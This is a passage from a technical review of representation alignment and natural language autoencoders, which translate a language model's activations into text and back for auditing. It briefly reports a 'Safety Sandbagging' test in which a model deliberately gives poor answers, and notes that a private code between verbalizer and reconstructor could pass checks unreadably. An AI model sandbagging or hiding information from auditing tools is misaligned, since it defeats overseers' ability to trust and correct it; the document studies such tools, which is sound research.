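The matched centres then serve as landmarks. Any embedding from either model can be described by its similarity to each of the 20 landmarks, and these descriptions are comparable across models. Because a single clustering is unreliable, Dar repeats the procedure 30 times and concatenates the results, which gives 600 numbers per embedding. For each embedding from the first model, the method finds the 50 embeddings from the other model with the most similar descriptions and takes their average as a provisional translation. It then computes the rotation that best fits these rough pairs, using the same formula that Conneau and colleagues used for words. It applies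 the rotation, finds new neighbours, fits again, and repeats this 50 to 100 times. A final correction uses 500 clusters.

Mini-vec2vec found between 96% and 100% of the matches for every pair in the table. It needed about 26,000 passages per side and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics card for vec2vec. Schnaus and colleagues confirmed the result in their own runs. Dar reports trouble only with GTR and GTE, where the method often reached a worse solution until he raised the number of clusters to 30, and even then accuracy stayed around 90%.

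A rotation cannot change the shape of a cloud of points, so its success means that these models had already arranged their embeddings in nearly the same shape. Rotations are also simple, and in the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, a learner needs less data when the candidate translators are simple. A rotation of a 768-dimensional space has about 295,000 free parameters, which is very few for a translator. The shapes are not identical, though. After the final step, translated vectors were closer to the correct vectors than to the others, but their average cosine similarity to the correct ones was only 0.49 to 0.71 with the common component removed.

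Both sides of this experiment were random halves of one dataset, so they contained the same themes in roughly the same proportions. This made their clusters easier to match than those of collections with different themes or proportions would be.

### Whether models converge on a common representation

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that separately trained models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. Jha and colleagues defend a stronger version for models with the same training objective and type of data, that one can learn to translate between them without any paired examples.

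Most tests of the hypothesis use pairs. Researchers feed images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then measure how similarly the two models arrange the items. The usual score takes the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates the scores of large models because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this by also scoring the models with the pairings shuffled. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the correction largely removed the trend towards convergence in several measures that compare whole spaces. The trend survived in measures of whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker, local form of convergence Aristotelian.

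You and colleagues argue that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour measures are local, but they also ignore distance, because they ask only which items are close. To separate the two, You and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 combinations in all, on 1,024 images with their texts. Their local measure was the overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Their global measure used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items into one network with the least total length, and counted how many links the two models' trees had in common. They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link between items $i$ and $j$ the weight

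$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X(i,j) - \log D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling. With $\tau = 0.1$, a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps about 39% of its weight. With $\tau = 0.01$, it keeps almost none.

Without the weights, agreement was above chance for all 204 combinations on both measures, and it generally rose with model size. At $\tau = 0.1$ the neighbour score fell to 39.2% of its unweighted value and the tree score to 34.9%. At $\tau = 0.01$ both were below 6%. Stricter weights can only lower a score, so part of this fall is expected. The advantage of larger models also faded, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

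The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap between trees mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbours. This is unsurprising, because an item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree (ties aside), and such links make up at least half of the tree. You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between their local and global scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* makes a similar argument against *Back into Plato's Cave*, which inferred from the collapse of neighbour overlap on larger test sets that models share coarse structure. As a test set grows, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the test gets stricter.

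*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it notes that the similarity measures are inconsistent. A more basic objection is that two models can agree without representing the same thing. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what fixes the content of a representation, and without one it "risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation". For instance, an image model and a text model might both group cows together because cows appear on grass in both photographs and articles. This matters less for the initial matching of the two spaces, where a shared correlation is as useful as a shared concept, than for saying what a vector means.

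### Matching images to text

Schnaus and colleagues asked whether the similarity between vision and language models is enough to find the matches when nobody supplies any. Their method starts from clusters, as Dar's does, but with a better search for the cluster matching. It then alternates between pairing up the items and refitting the rotation, in order to minimize

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} T_{ij}\,\|W x_i - y_j\|^2,$$

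where $W$ is the rotation and $T_{ij}$ records how far image $x_i$ is matched to text $y_j$. When the text space has more dimensions than the image space, $W$ also embeds the smaller space in the larger.

They tested seven vision models with three language models on a standard set of captioned photographs. With the new method, on average, 15.4% of the candidates were closer to the translated item than its true match was. The figure was 22.3% for mini-vec2vec, generally close to the 50% of random matching for vec2vec, and 0.06% for CLIP, which trained on 400 million image–text pairs. Among 5,000 captions, about 770 would rank ahead of the right one with the new method and about three with CLIP. The new method therefore finds the general area of a photograph's caption but not the caption itself. It also sorted small pictures into ten categories with an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with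 10% for guessing.

Schnaus and colleagues also aligned the photographs with captions from a different dataset, so the training data contained no true pairs. The error rose from 15.4% to 23.6%, mostly because one way of extracting text embeddings works poorly on those captions. This result is somewhat reassuring about mismatched collections, although both datasets consisted of careful descriptions of photographs. Most text on the web describes nothing visible, and Schnaus and colleagues expect it to be harder to align. Known pairs help a great deal. With 20 or fewer, their method's error was at least fourteen times lower than the strongest rival's.

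The method worked best where the two models' spaces were most alike. Across pairs of data types from seven scientific fields, a standard similarity measure called centered kernel alignment explained 69% of the variation in success, but calculating it requires matching items. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

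They also report that coarse clusters agree across models better than close neighbourhoods do. This may conflict less than it seems to with the finding that convergence is local, because the neighbourhoods in that finding can still be fairly coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and for an image of a giraffe they may just be other animals outdoors. Picking one caption out of thousands requires much finer agreement. The weak agreement on distances also suggests that the models lack this finer agreement, because a rotation can line up two clouds of points exactly only if the distances within them match.

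### Messages that networks invent

Some networks produce messages of their own, which makes them a closer parallel to a foreign language. Levy and colleagues trained two networks to play a guessing game. The sender receives a photograph and produces six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The receiver uses only these symbols to pick the photograph out of ten. The training rewards correct choices but doesn't specify what the symbols mean. The receiver chose correctly between 71% and 80% of the time, depending on the version of the game.

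Levy and colleagues took a language model trained on English, trained it further on the messages, and then applied denoising and back-translation to unpaired messages and English captions. They could score the translations because every message came from a photograph with known captions. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 BLEU, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained networks. Scores were highest for the game in which the other nine photographs each belonged to a different category, and lowest for the game in which all nine belonged to the same broad group as the target, such as animals. On a measure of how well a text fits an image, the best translations scored 0.19, real captions 0.29 and the untrained baseline 0.15.

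The translations usually get the main subject right. The system translated one message, about a white table with a laptop and another monitor, as "A table with a laptop and a mouse", though the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the system had learned how long captions usually are and added something plausible to reach that length.

These results support unpaired translation less strongly than the gap between 9.2 and 0.07 suggests. The English captions described the same collection of photographs that the networks saw, so the two sides had the same subject matter. The translations of the untrained networks' messages, which scored 0.07, also used very few different words. A fluent caption of the wrong photograph would probably score well above that, because captions of this kind share many stock phrases. Translation was also easier because the game's messages consist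 of separate symbols, which a translation system can relate to words.

UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a report on a student-scale project, describes translating vector messages into words using labelled examples. A speaker network saw five simple objects and which of them were selected by a rule such as "red and circle". It produced a vector of 12 numbers, which a listener network had to use to identify the selected objects. The pair succeeded 99.56% of the time. A third network then learned to translate the vectors into three-word rules from about 1.4 million examples labelled with the correct rule. It got the whole rule right in 38.17% of cases, or 43.24% if any rule that selects the same objects counts as correct.

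Much of the translator's failure was grammatical, since only 61% of its outputs were valid rules. UniReps attributes this to a design that chose each word separately. Of the valid rules, 70.81% picked out the right objects. The translator may also have failed because the vectors carried information besides the rule, perhaps about the particular objects on display. This is probable because vectors for the same rule were only moderately similar once the common component was removed. The vector had to let the listener choose the right objects, but nothing in the game required it to express the rule that the experimenters had used. The labels recorded the experimenters' description of the task, so they did not establish what the vectors meant.

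### Finished embeddings and activations

Most of the vectors in these experiments are final embeddings of whole texts or images. Many come from models trained to place items with similar meanings close together, which gives the clouds clusters to match. An activation in the middle of a language model's computation instead helps to predict the next tokens, and it may encode a planned rhyme or a half-finished calculation as well as the topic of the text. You et al. did examine internal layers of language models, but they used one vector per text and kept the layers that matched best with an image model. These experiments don't establish that the activations at one position, over many inputs, form a cloud with the same shape as the embeddings of their correct descriptions. Measuring that similarity would also require having the correct descriptions.

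Even a perfect match would only produce a vector in another space, which must still be decoded into words. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails into the space of a model they could query, then applied an existing tool that guesses a text from its embedding. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that 80% of the reconstructed emails revealed some information about the original, which is a low bar, and the sample was only 50 emails. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as a garbled remark about an employee complaint to the public. Schnaus and colleagues turned captions into pictures by passing the translated vectors to an image generator, which got the broad scene right but often missed the details.

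In both cases, a decoder for the target space produced the words or pictures, and people could build that decoder because they knew which texts or images the space's vectors came from. The same kind of decoder could work on an activation translated into a sentence embedding, but its output could contain only what a sentence embedding records, and only as precisely as the match allows. Reading the activation directly requires a decoder for activations, which training a round trip through text is meant to produce.

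## How a round trip through text is trained

A natural language autoencoder translates the activations of one layer of one language model, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the target. They pick a layer between the target's middle and its end. Both halves of the autoencoder start with the target's weights. The verbalizer is a full copy, and the reconstructor is a copy without the layers above the chosen one.

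For example, one passage from their paper describes a political purge in Korea in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of a name: "is described in detail in the Annals of the Jos". The next letters should be "eon", for the Joseon dynasty. The task is to describe the activation at the last token, and then to rebuild the activation from the description.

### From the activation to a description

The program first scales the activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. Some models, such as Google's Gemma-3-27B, produce a few activations far longer than the rest, and these would otherwise dominate any measure of error.

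The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that sets its role as a careful AI researcher, marks a vector's position with two tags, and includes instructions to explain the vector in four or five short snippets. A placeholder token stands between the tags. The program multiplies the activation by a constant $\alpha$ and passes the result to the first layer in place of the token's embedding. The layers then process it like any other token.

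The first layer never normally receives a vector from deep inside the network, so it is not obvious that this should work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that it works because $\alpha$ is large. Each layer adds an update to the running vector, and a long vector barely changes direction when a short one is added to it. The activation may therefore pass almost intact through the early layers until it reaches a depth where the weights can use it. To choose $\alpha$, they trained verbalizers at several scales, once on correct summaries and once on randomized ones, and took the scale at which the correct summaries made the most difference. These trials led to a rough rule of setting $\alpha$ to the 75th percentile of the lengths of the layer's activations. In informal tests, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) worked slightly better than a constant.

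The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same activation gets a different description each time. Training works by comparing these descriptions.

### From the description back to an activation

The reconstructor receives only the description. Its prompt presents the description as a text and stops at the point where a summary of that text would begin. The model processes this prompt up to the chosen layer, and the program takes the vector $v$ at the last token. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), $v$ cannot serve as the reconstruction itself, because it is the state of the layer after a fixed prompt with a description inside. A learned affine map turns it into one:

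$$\hat h = Av + b.$$

The reconstructor is smaller than the verbalizer because it leaves out the upper layers. In the pair for layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B listed on Hugging Face's *NLA Models* page, the verbalizer has 27 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 19 billion.

Starting from the target's weights also makes the reconstructor easier to train. A description that mentions a Korean royal chronicle will produce activations in the reconstructor somewhat like those that text about such a chronicle produces in the target, so training only has to refine this resemblance.

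### Measuring the error

Let $h$ be an activation, $\mathcal H$ the distribution of the layer's activations over a large body of text, and $z$ a description. The two halves, $AV$ and $AR$, train to minimize the average squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{h\sim\mathcal H}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\|h-AR(z)\|^2\right].$$

If the reconstruction $\hat h$ also has length 1, the squared distance depends only on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

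$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,h\cdot\hat h = 2(1-\cos(h,\hat h)).$$

A cosine of 0.8 therefore means a squared error of 0.4. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the error as 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a vector at right angles to the original and 4 for one in the opposite direction.

Whether 0.4 is good depends on how much the activations differ from one another. The fraction of variance explained takes this into account by comparing the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

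$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_{h\sim\mathcal H}\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

If the variance in the denominator is 0.8, an error of 0.4 gives an FVE of 0.5. Hugging Face's *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, which documents an unofficial reproduction of the method on the newer Gemma 4, uses a lower variance of about 0.63. The same cosine of 0.8 would then give an FVE of only 0.36.

The reason is the common component that Dar described in text embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the variance equals $1-\|\bar h\|^2$, so a variance of 0.63 means that the average vector has a length of about 0.61. This is also the average cosine between the activations and their mean. A reconstructor could therefore reach a cosine of 0.61 by outputting the mean vector for every input, so a cosine of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

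Comparisons of FVE between projects also require care. Suppose that one stretches the average vector to length 1 before using it as the baseline guess. Its error rises from 0.63 to 0.78, and the same reconstruction now scores 0.49 where it scored 0.36 before. (This seems to be the baseline that the documentation of the Gemma 4 reproduction rejects as inflated.)

### Why the two halves learn differently

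The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Each description the verbalizer writes is an input, and the activation it came from is the known target. The error changes smoothly with the reconstructor's weights, so one can calculate which small change to each weight would reduce it, and then make those changes.

This calculation fails for the verbalizer because it outputs sampled words, which can't change by small amounts. A small change to one of its weights might raise the probability of the word "dynasty" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the sampled word is still either "dynasty" or something else, so no gradient passes back through it. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, a post about an independent version of the method, Chalnev reports trying a smooth substitute for sampling, so far without success.

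The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the better ones. The reward is the negative of the reconstruction error. For publicly available target models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each description against the others in its group. As *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) defines it, the advantage of description $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

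$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose that the verbalizer writes four descriptions of the activation at "Jos", with invented errors as follows.

| Description | Squared error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal text about Asian history | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.4 |
| A Korean chronicle of court politics | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| A Korean chronicle's title that stops at "Jos" | 0.30 | −0.30 | 1.4 |
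| A dynasty's name that stops halfway | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

The mean reward is −0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so a difference of 0.10 from the mean becomes an advantage of about 1.4. Training then raises the probability of every token in the third description and lowers that of every token in the first. The other two descriptions have an advantage of zero, so they have no effect. GRPO also limits how much a single batch can change a token's probability.

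Only comparisons within the group matter. If all four errors were larger by 0.5, the advantages would be the same, so activations that are hard to describe count as much as easy ones. Every token in the third description gets the same advantage, including any that did nothing for the reconstruction. Over many groups, training should stop favoring useless phrases, because they appear in bad descriptions as often as in good ones, but learning this way is slow. Chalnev suggests using the reconstructor's gradients to work out which tokens helped.

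Each training step updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor in parallel on the same batch. Each update leaves the other half unchanged, and the verbalizer's update uses the reconstructor to score its descriptions. By the next batch, the reconstructor has changed slightly and is better at reconstructing from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. The two halves can thus adapt to each other's patterns, which could eventually include patterns that no human reader would understand.

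In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. In the example, this changes the advantages to about −1.3, −0.1, 1.5 and −0.1, which slightly favours the best description. They introduced the logarithm to handle the unusually long vectors of Gemma-3-27B, but it was no longer needed for this after they scaled all activations to length 1. Informal experiments suggest that removing it slows training but makes the descriptions substantially better written at the same FVE.

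### The warm start

Training is unstable if the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as plain copies of the target. The verbalizer has never received an inner activation in place of a token embedding, so it produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce descriptions that the verbalizer produces, so at this stage it reinforces some form of nonsense, which the reconstructor learns to decode. In some early runs that started this way, the text degenerated into garble while the FVE rose. The loss doesn't prevent this, because a garbled string can identify an activation as well as a sentence can.

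Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off passages at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize each passage. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

The word "summary" is a little misleading, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask Claude to imagine a language model that has to predict what comes next, and to list the four or five features that this model must be thinking about. The last feature must describe the end of the passage. For the Korean example, Claude lists the formal style of a historical chronicle, the account of a cabinet meeting about to begin, and the need to complete "Jos" before anything else can follow. The researchers admit that the prompt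 is leading. They wanted the summaries to resemble the descriptions that the verbalizer would eventually have to write.

After the warm start, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from where it began. Training maximizes the average reward minus

$$\beta\,D_{\text{KL}} = \beta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim AV}\left[\log\frac{AV(z\mid h)}{AV_{\text{init}}(z\mid h)}\right],$$

where $AV_{\text{init}}$ is the verbalizer as it stood after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction compares how likely the verbalizer is to write a description now with how likely it was at the beginning. A string of garble that the initial verbalizer would almost never have written makes this fraction enormous. A fluent sentence in the usual style costs little, whether or not it is true. The penalty thus protects the readability of the descriptions and does nothing directly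 for their accuracy.

### How much supervision remains

Because of the warm start, the method is not strictly unsupervised and begins with more help than unsupervised machine translation did. Conneau and colleagues inferred their first dictionary from two unpaired collections, whereas the summaries come from a model that was given the passage.

However, the summaries are only guesses. If the activation contains information that Claude failed to guess, the descriptions can include it only after the round-trip training, which uses no summaries.

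Experimenters tested how much of the summaries survives that training by altering the summaries for Qwen2.5-7B. They ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and after the warm start the verbalizer added the sentence to all its descriptions. The round-trip training removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the wording of the summaries, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and remarks about Carthage used up space without helping the reconstructor.

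The round trip is much less effective at changing the form of the descriptions. At the end of training, the verbalizers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still write in the style of Claude's summaries, in short paragraphs with topic headings. A quick further experiment on Qwen2.5-7B used the last 64 tokens of each passage for the warm start instead of a summary. The finished verbalizer wrote imitations of the passages, such as a made-up extract from a diet cookbook for a text about diet recipes. Its FVE was 0.67, close to the 0.70 reached with the usual method. Even starting from deliberately false summaries lowers FVE only slightly, which is a serious problem for trusting the descriptions.

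The round trip therefore filters what the warm start puts in, and can add to it, but many kinds of text would satisfy it about equally well. The result reads like an analysis of a model's thoughts largely because of Claude's summaries, which began as guesses at those thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They hope to limit these biases by using mostly web-like text, where Claude has no assistant's personality to speculate about, but they did not study them carefully.

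In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added more supervision by having a language model compare each description with the passage and with several sampled continuations of it. The verbalizer got extra reward for specific claims that were supported and lost reward for false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague claim is rarely wrong, so they used it only for the last 50 iterations. This kind of supervision only works for claims that can be checked against the text, so it neither rewards nor penalizes claims about what the model itself is thinking.

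### Results and cost of the training

The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Round-trip training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the autoencoders evaluated by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. The released Qwen2.5-7B pair has an FVE of 0.752 on data like its training data, which was half chat and half web text, according to Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

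In the Gemma 4 reproduction on Hugging Face, the FVE after the warm start was 33% with the verbalizer's descriptions and 58% with the original model-written summaries. The reconstructor could therefore already do fairly well with a good text, but the verbalizer could not yet produce one. Further training raised the FVE to between 51% and 55%. The documentation describes 58% as a ceiling, but a description could in principle do better than a summary by including information that the summarizing model did not have access to. These figures come from only 20 test prompts, and the FVE on training batches was lower, at about 44%.

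Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Much of the variance in an activation apparently depends on the few words just before it. An FVE of 0.7 could therefore come from descriptions that convey mostly those words and little about anything deeper.

Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the round-trip stage took a day and a half on sixteen H100 graphics cards, or 576 card-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing's warm start used half a million summaries, one for each of five positions in 100,000 web documents. The round-trip stage then ran for 500 iterations, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation, or about a million descriptions in total.

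A trained autoencoder can work for more than one version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that theirs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, and apparently also to the pretrained model, though they did not study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports little loss of FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original target model.

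Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical at roughly that transcript length. For longer transcripts, an auditor has to choose which parts to read. Probes and sparse autoencoders need only simple arithmetic on each activation, so they can run over far more text.

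### Reading several activations at once

One way to reduce the cost is to average. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that can take the mean of the activations at $w$ neighbouring positions, each scaled to length 1:

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t) = \frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\|h(t-i)\|}.$$

With $w=64$, a transcript of 10,000 tokens takes 157 descriptions. Averaging weakens any signal present at only one position but can strengthen one that persists throughout the window, because details specific to each position cancel out. A quarter of the training examples used windows of 4 to 256 positions, and the rest used a single position.

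Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer more input to improve its descriptions. Information may be easier to find at other depths, so they included the activations of layers 8 to 35 at the same position, in 28 separate slots. A 29th slot holds a weighted average of transformed activations from all earlier positions. The weights depend on how well each earlier activation, after another learned transformation, matches the current one, so training can determine which parts of the context to use.

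The reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24, because training it to rebuild additional layers brought no clear benefit. So even with the wider input, the verbalizer earns no reward for mentioning a fact that is visible at layer 12 but does not help to rebuild layer 24.

### Earlier proposals

The idea of checking a description by rebuilding the activation from it is a few years old. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with independently proposing a similar architecture in 2023, which the two called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised on the early stages of the natural language autoencoder. The closest precedent that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite for the step from text to activation is HyperSteer, a language model trained to turn a written prompt into a steering vector, a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

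Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025), in *Neurons to Words*, used labelled data instead of a round trip to translate activations into text. The activations came from a small image network that recognizes handwritten digits. They inspected its first layer with visualization tools and chose seven shapes for the translations, including diagonals, corners and ellipses. They then generated 15,000 images containing these shapes, each with an automatic description such as "Image with 3 shapes: 1 corner, 1 vertical, 1 checkerboard", and labelled 100 real digits by hand.

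Each image produced 1,568 activation values. Writing these out as numbers would have taken about 20,000 tokens, so Puglisi and colleagues replaced each value with one of five letters, from "z" for zero to "v" for very high, which cut the length to about 1,000 tokens. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, to predict the string of letters and then the description. The training on letters was unsupervised, but the translation relied entirely on labelled examples.

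The labels describe the images in a vocabulary drawn from what the researchers had already found in the layer, so the interpreter could not report a pattern they had overlooked. A round trip removes this restriction because it rewards a description for how well the activation can be reconstructed from it, whatever words the description uses.

### An independent version

Chalnev arrived at almost the same method as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at about the same time. The table compares Chalnev's version with Bazzani and Mossing's baseline, which follows the recipe of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Both use Qwen3-8B as the target model.

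| | Natural language autoencoder | Cycle-consistent activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 24 | 18 |
| Where the activation enters | In place of a token embedding | Added to the running vector at layer 1 |
| Warm start | Model-written summaries for 500,000 positions | About 50,000 examples of answering questions and predicting nearby tokens |
| Round-trip training | 500 iterations, 8 descriptions per activation | 4,000 steps, 4 descriptions per activation |
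| Reward | Negative squared error | Cosine similarity |
| Penalty for drifting from | The model at the start of the run | The original Qwen3-8B |
| Longest description | 150 tokens | 128 tokens |

Chalnev used LoRA for both halves, so training adjusted small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged. Chalnev's reconstructor takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions in the description, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the vector at the last position.

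For vectors of length 1, the negative squared error is twice the cosine minus 2. GRPO's advantages don't change when every reward is doubled or reduced by 2, so the two rewards give the same advantages for these vectors. In the comments on *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, a reader objects that a cosine ignores the length of the activation, and the reply suggests squared error as a reasonable alternative. Squared error would help only if the activations kept their original lengths, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale them to length 1 first.

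Chalnev's reconstructions have a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with the originals. This could mean an FVE of 0.5 or below 0.4, depending on the variance at that layer, so the reconstructions are hard to compare with those of the natural language autoencoders.

The warm start is probably the more important difference. In part of Chalnev's warm start, the verbalizer learned to predict the tokens around an activation, and the finished verbalizer mostly guesses at the surrounding text. For example, given the activation at "She" in a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, it describes a Sarah who gives away marbles. Chalnev expects the round trip to reinforce whatever kind of text the verbalizer starts with, whether descriptions or guesses at the surrounding text. This fits the experiment in which a verbalizer that began by quoting passages ended up imitating them. But the two versions also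 differ in layer, length of training and penalty, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference is due to the warm start.

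## What the descriptions capture and miss when the answer is known

Nobody can list everything an activation contains, but an experimenter can sometimes be confident of one thing it should contain. For example, an activation from the end of a Finnish news story probably reflects that the text is in Finnish. The experimenter can have the verbalizer describe the activation and check whether a reader could name the language from the description. If so, the verbalizer may have read the language from the activation, or it may have inferred Finnish from another clue, such as a mention of Helsinki.

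### Tests on Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of this kind and ran them on autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A grading model reads the descriptions and judges whether they reveal the known fact. One test is a classification task. Another, Safety Sandbagging, involves a model deliberately giving poor answers, for instance because it objects to the request. A third uses a transcript of about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. As Bazzani and Mossing describe it, the square always marks either the right option or a wrong one, and the descriptions should reveal which. The descriptions also revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that one could infer from the conversation.

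Scores on these tests rose in all three models as round-trip training raised the FVE. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in the classification score for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the chosen activation may lack the information, that the test may be noisy, or that the information would be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer. High starting scores probably also limited the gains, since the warm start had already trained the verbalizer to summarize the text.

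The Opus autoencoder did best on four of the five tests, although its FVE was the lowest of the three throughout. This is a reason not to rank autoencoders for different models by their FVE. It doesn't show that the Opus autoencoder is the best of the three, because the target models and training budgets differed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five tests. So although the scores can show that one checkpoint of an autoencoder is more informative than another, they can't show that a description contains anything an auditor couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

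### Comparison with linear probes

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev first ran an easy check. He generated a description of each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt the activation from the description, and compared the result with all 1,000 originals. The correct original was the closest match 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, so a description can pass this check while leaving out nearly everything in the activation. A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor would also pass. Chalnev therefore takes the result as a sign that the round trip works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

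The harder test compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. GPT-5 answered the same questions from the descriptions. The table gives the accuracy for the activation at the last token and then for an average over all positions in the text.

| Task | Probe, last token | Description, last token | Probe, average | Description, average |
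|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| Gender of a person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% | 96.2% | 70.8% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 63.4% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% | 99.2% | 54.8% |
| Language, after multilingual training | 99.5% | 78.5% | 99.2% | 85.5% |

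The probes did better than the descriptions in every comparison. The descriptions came closest on the topic of a news story and did much worse on a person's gender. This fits Chalnev's examples, in which a description often keeps the situation but changes the people in it. The descriptions at first did no better than guessing on language. Chalnev suspected this was because the verbalizer had trained only on English, and a version that also trained on other languages did much better.

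The comparison favours the probe, which is trained to answer one question. A description is short, and the verbalizer selects what to mention without being given the question. Chalnev concludes that if the question is known in advance, one should train a probe. The case for descriptions then depends on how useful they are for questions nobody thought to ask, which a test with a fixed question cannot measure very well.

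Chalnev's arithmetic test separates what the activation holds from what the description conveys. The target model reads an expression such as "4 * 7 = ", and the verbalizer describes the activation at the final space. The test had 50 problems at each level of difficulty. The descriptions gave the exact answer for 46% of the problems with one-digit answers and for none of those with two- or three-digit answers. The answer's first digit appeared in 52% of the descriptions for two-digit answers and 24% for three-digit answers. Some of these matches are probably luck, because the descriptions mostly contained numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the problem.

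These activations came from the middle of the network, so the model might not have worked out the answer yet. To check, Chalnev trained a linear probe on activations from the same position. It got the first digit of the two-digit answers right every time. So the information was there, in a form that a linear classifier could use, and about half of the descriptions left it out. (Chalnev doesn't say whether the probe faced problems it had not trained on. If they were all products of two single digits, there are only a few dozen of them, and a probe could memorize the answers.)

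### Knowledge the model does not report

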